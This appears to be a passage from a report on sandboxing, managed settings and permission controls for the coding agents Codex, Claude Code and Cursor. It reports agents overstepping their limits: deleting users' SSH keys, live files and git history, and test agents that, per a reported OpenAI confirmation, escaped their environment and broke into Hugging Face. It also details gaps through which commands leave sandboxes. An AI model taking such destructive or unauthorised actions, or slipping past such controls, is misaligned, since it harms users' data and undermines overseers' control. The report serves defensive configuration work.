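Some users have reported deletions that a classifier allowed, although the evidence is weak. yurukusa (2026), in *How to Stop Claude Code from Deleting Your Files*, lists a report that auto mode approved deleting a user's SSH keys, but yurukusa also publishes a tool for blocking such commands. The CyberSec Guru's blog post *Anatomy of a Catastrophe* describes an accident in July 2026 involving a command that appeared to clear a few cache folders. One of its variables was empty, so it tried to delete the whole system. The post claims that the classifier allowed the command and then blocked the agent's attempts to stop it. Without independent confirmation, these reports justify testing classifiers on similar commands, but they can't be used to estimate how often classifiers fail.

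### When prevention fails

Even an enforced boundary can fail. OpenAI later confirmed that in July 2026, agents it was testing left their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Backups limited the damage in several of these accidents. Tassos had a backup on another drive, and PocketOS got its data back because Railway could recover a volume that its interface had shown as gone. An undo period also helps, whether an agent, a faulty script or a tired employee deleted the data.

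The backup has to be somewhere the agent can't delete it. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a Claude Code user who asked it to repair a test copy of a project. The copy contained Windows folder links to the live files. During a clean-up, the agent followed the links and deleted about 48,000 live files, along with the git history needed to restore them. A copy of the repository on another server would have survived. The account comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so its details are hard to check.

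### What accident reports leave out

People write about an agent that deletes a database, but when a sandbox blocks the same deletion, the developer sees an error message and usually carries on working. Public reports therefore can't show how many accidents a control prevented. Anthropic has published examples of actions its classifier blocked, but they provide only a small part of the missing information.

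Public reports also can't show how often accidents happen. Many users probably never report a lost folder, especially if they had a backup, while a dramatic post can attract coverage around the world. Counting entries in the AI Incident Database doesn't solve this, because it groups similar cases involving the same system under the first one reported, so one entry may represent several accidents.

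These accidents also don't show how much more dangerous it is to skip approvals. The permission mode is clear in only one of the four, the Antigravity accident. Even with a longer list, we would need to know how often people use each mode, because a popular mode would produce many accidents even if it were no more dangerous than the others.

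## Administrators, operating systems and rules: who can make isolation compulsory

Developers working on their own machines can turn off any of the local sandboxes described so far. In a company, an administrator can remove that choice with managed settings, which users cannot override. Codex, Claude Code and Cursor all support managed settings, but each leaves gaps, and none can enforce a sandbox that the operating system cannot run.

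### What administrators can lock

OpenAI's *Managed configuration* separates managed defaults from requirements. A managed default sets how Codex starts. Developers can change it during a session, but Codex restores it at the next launch. A requirement limits which values developers can choose. If the administrator allows only the `read-only` and `workspace-write` sandbox modes and a developer requests full access with `--yolo`, Codex switches to a permitted setting and notifies the developer.

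Administrators can also block reads of particular files, such as the SSH keys in the earlier `npm install` example. Codex then won't run with full access, because it couldn't enforce the rule without a sandbox. But on native Windows the rule covers only Codex's own file tools, so a package script started from the shell could still read the keys.

In Claude Code, administrators can require the sandbox and separately disable `bypassPermissions` mode. They can also ban individual commands, but this is a weak way to control network access. Anthropic warns that a rule against `curl` doesn't match the same program called by its full path, `/usr/bin/curl`. A locked list of domains applies however the command is written.

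Cursor lets administrators choose which run modes their team can use and set the network rules for sandboxed commands. On Enterprise plans, they can also require approval before the agent reads files outside the workspace. To enforce that policy, they also have to remove Run Everything mode, where it doesn't apply.

A company can accidentally weaken Cursor's protection by restricting which models its developers can use. If it blocks Claude Haiku 4.5, Auto-review may become unavailable even though the company allows it. Developers then use Allowlist mode, which has no classifier and makes the sandbox optional.

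| Control | Codex | Claude Code | Cursor |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Rule out running everything without a sandbox | Allow only the two sandboxed modes | Require the sandbox | Remove Run Everything mode |
| Limit the network | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limit reading | Yes, but not for shell commands on native Windows | Yes, for sandboxed commands | Yes, on Enterprise plans |
| How commands can still leave the sandbox | Saved allow rules | Excluded commands | Reruns that the classifier or user approves |

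Other coding agents have similar controls. Snowflake's *Managed settings (organization policy)* describes a setting that forces the sandbox on. Under a managed policy, Snowflake also blocks its skip-approvals flag unless the administrator permits it, whereas Claude Code administrators have to block the equivalent flag themselves.

### Requiring Claude Code's sandbox

Anthropic gives administrators this configuration:

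```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

The `sandbox` line groups the three settings below it:

- `enabled` turns the sandbox on, and developers can't turn it off in their own settings.
- `failIfUnavailable` stops Claude Code from starting without the sandbox. If the sandbox passes the startup check but fails later, the session stays open and refuses sandboxed commands.
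- `allowUnsandboxedCommands`, when set to `false`, prevents Claude from rerunning a blocked command outside the sandbox. It also makes Claude Code ignore settings in a repository that would loosen the sandbox.

These lines restrict what commands can reach but don't control approvals. Until recently, turning on the sandbox also let most sandboxed commands run without a prompt. Since version 2.1.324, that has required a separate setting, according to Anthropic's settings reference.

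The configuration also leaves credential files readable unless the administrator blocks them. A further setting, `allowManagedReadPathsOnly`, stops developers from reopening blocked folders.

### Commands developers can still exclude

In June 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that developers could always add to `excludedCommands`, the list of commands that run outside the sandbox. Administrators could lock the lists of allowed domains and readable paths, but not `excludedCommands`.

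Anthropic has partly closed the gap. When an administrator requires the sandbox with the configuration above, Claude Code now ignores exclusions in a repository's settings files, so a downloaded project can't exempt its own build script. But Anthropic's November documentation still says that "no managed-only lock covers this list", and exclusions in a developer's personal settings still apply. A developer tired of failed installs can exclude `npm *`, which lets the malicious package from the earlier example run with full access.

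A command excluded from the sandbox still needs approval under the current permission mode. Administrators can preserve that check by disabling `bypassPermissions` and setting Claude Code to ignore developers' own allow rules. The classifier then reviews an excluded package install in auto mode, and the developer sees a prompt in Manual mode, but either can miss a malicious package.

Codex has a similar gap, since a developer's saved `allow` rule can let a command run outside the sandbox. Administrators can override that rule by making Codex prompt for the command or refuse it, but OpenAI's guide describes no setting that makes Codex ignore all such rules.

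### When a policy doesn't take effect

A company can write a strict policy and still have developers working without it.

Claude Code accepts managed settings from several places, including Anthropic's servers, a company's device management system and a file on the computer. By default, it uses the highest-ranked source that contains a policy and skips most settings from the others, according to Anthropic. If a company requires the sandbox in a file on every laptop and someone later sets a default model in Anthropic's web console, Claude Code would normally apply the model setting and skip the sandbox requirement without a warning, because the console ranks higher. The `/status` command shows which sources were skipped, and administrators can set Claude Code to merge the sources instead.

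Before version 2.1.283, one invalid value could make Claude Code discard almost the entire sandbox policy. It now replaces most invalid on-off settings with the stricter choice. The exception is `failIfUnavailable`, which it drops so that a typing error can't stop everyone in the company from working. A policy file with the wrong access permissions is more dangerous, because if the developer's account can't read it and the machine has no other policy, Claude Code starts without one.

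Codex can download requirements from OpenAI when someone signs in with a Business or Enterprise account. In June, OpenAI said that Codex would continue without them if the download failed and it had no valid saved copy. The documentation may be out of date on this point, so administrators should test this case on the version they use. They can also put the requirements in a system file, which doesn't depend on a download.

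Developers with administrator rights on their laptops can edit Claude Code's managed settings file, although device management software can restore it on a schedule. They can also use a different agent, since Claude Code's settings don't apply to other products.

Dev containers have the same weakness. A team can commit a container definition to its repository, but as of November Anthropic still called this "a convention rather than an enforcement boundary", because Claude Code can also run outside the container. To make the container compulsory, a company has to use device management or software allowlisting to stop people from running the agent anywhere else.

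### How OpenAI runs Codex for its own staff

In May 2026, OpenAI published parts of the configuration its own developers use. The requirements allow only the two sandboxed modes, and Auto-review handles requests to go outside the sandbox. OpenAI varies some settings by team or environment to test them.

The network policy allows expected sites, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The published example allows OpenAI's own domains and Microsoft's login service but blocks `pastebin.com`, a site where anyone can post text. Web searches use only OpenAI's stored copies of pages. Codex keeps its login credentials in the operating system's protected store, and employees must sign in through the company's workspace, which lets OpenAI keep records of their activity.

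OpenAI gives up some isolation for convenience. It makes the whole `~/development` folder writable, so an agent working on one project can change other projects stored there. Its rules also let some read-only commands run outside the sandbox without approval, including `kubectl get`, which displays information about a company's server clusters. Although it only reads data, `kubectl get` can display passwords stored in the cluster if the developer's account has access to them.

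OpenAI also monitors what its agents do. Ordinary security software may report that a program tried to make an unusual connection, but not whether the developer wanted it. Codex's logs include the developer's request, the approval decisions, the results of tool calls and any blocked connections. After an alert, an AI agent reads these logs and helps OpenAI's security team decide whether the action was expected, a harmless mistake or a real problem.

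This is useful evidence that a company can require the sandbox and still get work done, but OpenAI sells the product it describes. OpenAI doesn't report how many employees the policy covers, how often the sandbox blocks something, or what has gone wrong.

### An outside example from Apache

Magpie, an Apache open-source project, helps maintainers use coding agents. Some of its users handle reports of security flaws that aren't public yet, so a leak could give attackers a head start. Magpie's *Secure agent setup* explains how to limit what an agent can reach, mainly with Claude Code's sandbox.

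The setup blocks sandboxed commands from reading the home folder, except for the project and a short list of paths that development tools need. It also starts the agent with cleaned environment variables, so tokens from the developer's terminal don't carry over by accident. The terminal shows whether the sandbox is on, and a warning appears when the agent tries to bypass it.

Even this strict setup runs some commands outside the sandbox. GitHub's `gh` tool needs login details from the operating system's protected store, but the sandbox blocks access to it. Magpie therefore excludes `gh` from the sandbox and relies on permission rules. Claude Code asks for the user's approval before `gh` changes anything and refuses to run commands that would print the user's token.

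Those exclusions are in the repository's settings file. If a contributor's employer requires the sandbox through managed settings, Claude Code ignores the repository's exclusions to protect against malicious repositories, even when this one is carefully configured. `gh` will then probably fail until the contributor copies the `gh` exclusion into their personal settings.

The project also guards against delayed attacks. Sandboxed commands can read the folder where `uv`, a Python tool, keeps its installed programs, but they can't write to it. Some of those programs later run outside the sandbox, so a command that could replace one could easily escape.

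By default, Apache Magpie waits a week before adopting a new version of a sandbox component, in case the release has problems. But it installs the latest Claude Code immediately because new versions contain security fixes. Its verification step fails if the installed version of Claude Code is too old.

None of this is compulsory. Maintainers have to install the setup and keep it up to date, and Magpie itself states that it reduces the risk without eliminating it.

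### What the operating system can support

Operating systems don't confine coding agents automatically. Each product has to request the restrictions, and what it can request depends on the platform.

| Product | macOS | Linux | Windows |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Codex | Seatbelt | bubblewrap and seccomp | Its own sandbox, or the Linux one in WSL2 |
| Claude Code | Seatbelt | bubblewrap, with optional seccomp | Only through WSL2 |
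| Cursor | Seatbelt | Landlock and seccomp, with bubblewrap as a fallback | Through WSL2, as of February 2026 |

On macOS, all three depend on Seatbelt, whose command-line tool Apple has deprecated. Even if Apple never removes it, a system update can cause problems. Apache Magpie reports that on macOS 26, one of its link-checking tools rejected every outside website when run in the sandbox, even though the sites' security certificates were valid. The project now runs that tool offline.

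The AppArmor restriction that interferes with Codex on Ubuntu 24.04 also affects Claude Code. Anthropic also recommends an AppArmor profile for bubblewrap. This profile makes no exception for commands inside the sandbox. Installing it requires administrator rights, so a company that makes the sandbox compulsory should first install the profile on every affected machine. Otherwise, the agent may be unable to run commands.

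Windows has the largest gap in sandboxing support. Haugland and colleagues explain that most of its sandboxing features were designed for browsers and don't work with general development tools. In February, they said Cursor was working with Microsoft to get the missing features. OpenAI has already built its own Windows sandbox for Codex.

If an administrator deploys the three-line configuration for Claude Code to native Windows laptops, `failIfUnavailable` stops the agent from starting. Anthropic suggests applying the policy only to macOS and Linux, or having Windows developers use WSL2 or a container.

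A company could move its developers to WSL2 to get a sandbox and still leave them able to change the policy that requires the sandbox, because they can edit the folder inside WSL2 where Claude Code looks for managed settings. Anthropic's `wslInheritsWindowsSettings` setting applies the policy from the Windows side instead.

### Law and official advice

No law appears to specifically require companies to run coding agents in a sandbox. General data protection laws still apply, and a company may decide that a sandbox helps it comply.

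Anthropic's sample managed settings for organisations with its HIPAA configuration include a sandbox, a list of allowed domains and protection for credentials. HIPAA, the American health privacy law, requires organisations to safeguard health data, but using a sandbox is Anthropic's recommendation, not a legal requirement.

Other guidance is also advisory. OpenAI advises administrators to reserve full access for controlled containers. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns users that Claude Code could reach protected university data on their computers. It says the most common mistake is assuming that the built-in sandbox restricts everything Claude does.

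For now, a binding rule is most likely to come from an employer, which can forbid staff from running agents without isolation and enforce much of that ban through managed settings. Freelancers and hobbyists usually have no administrator, so they have only the protection that the product turns on by default or that they set up themselves.
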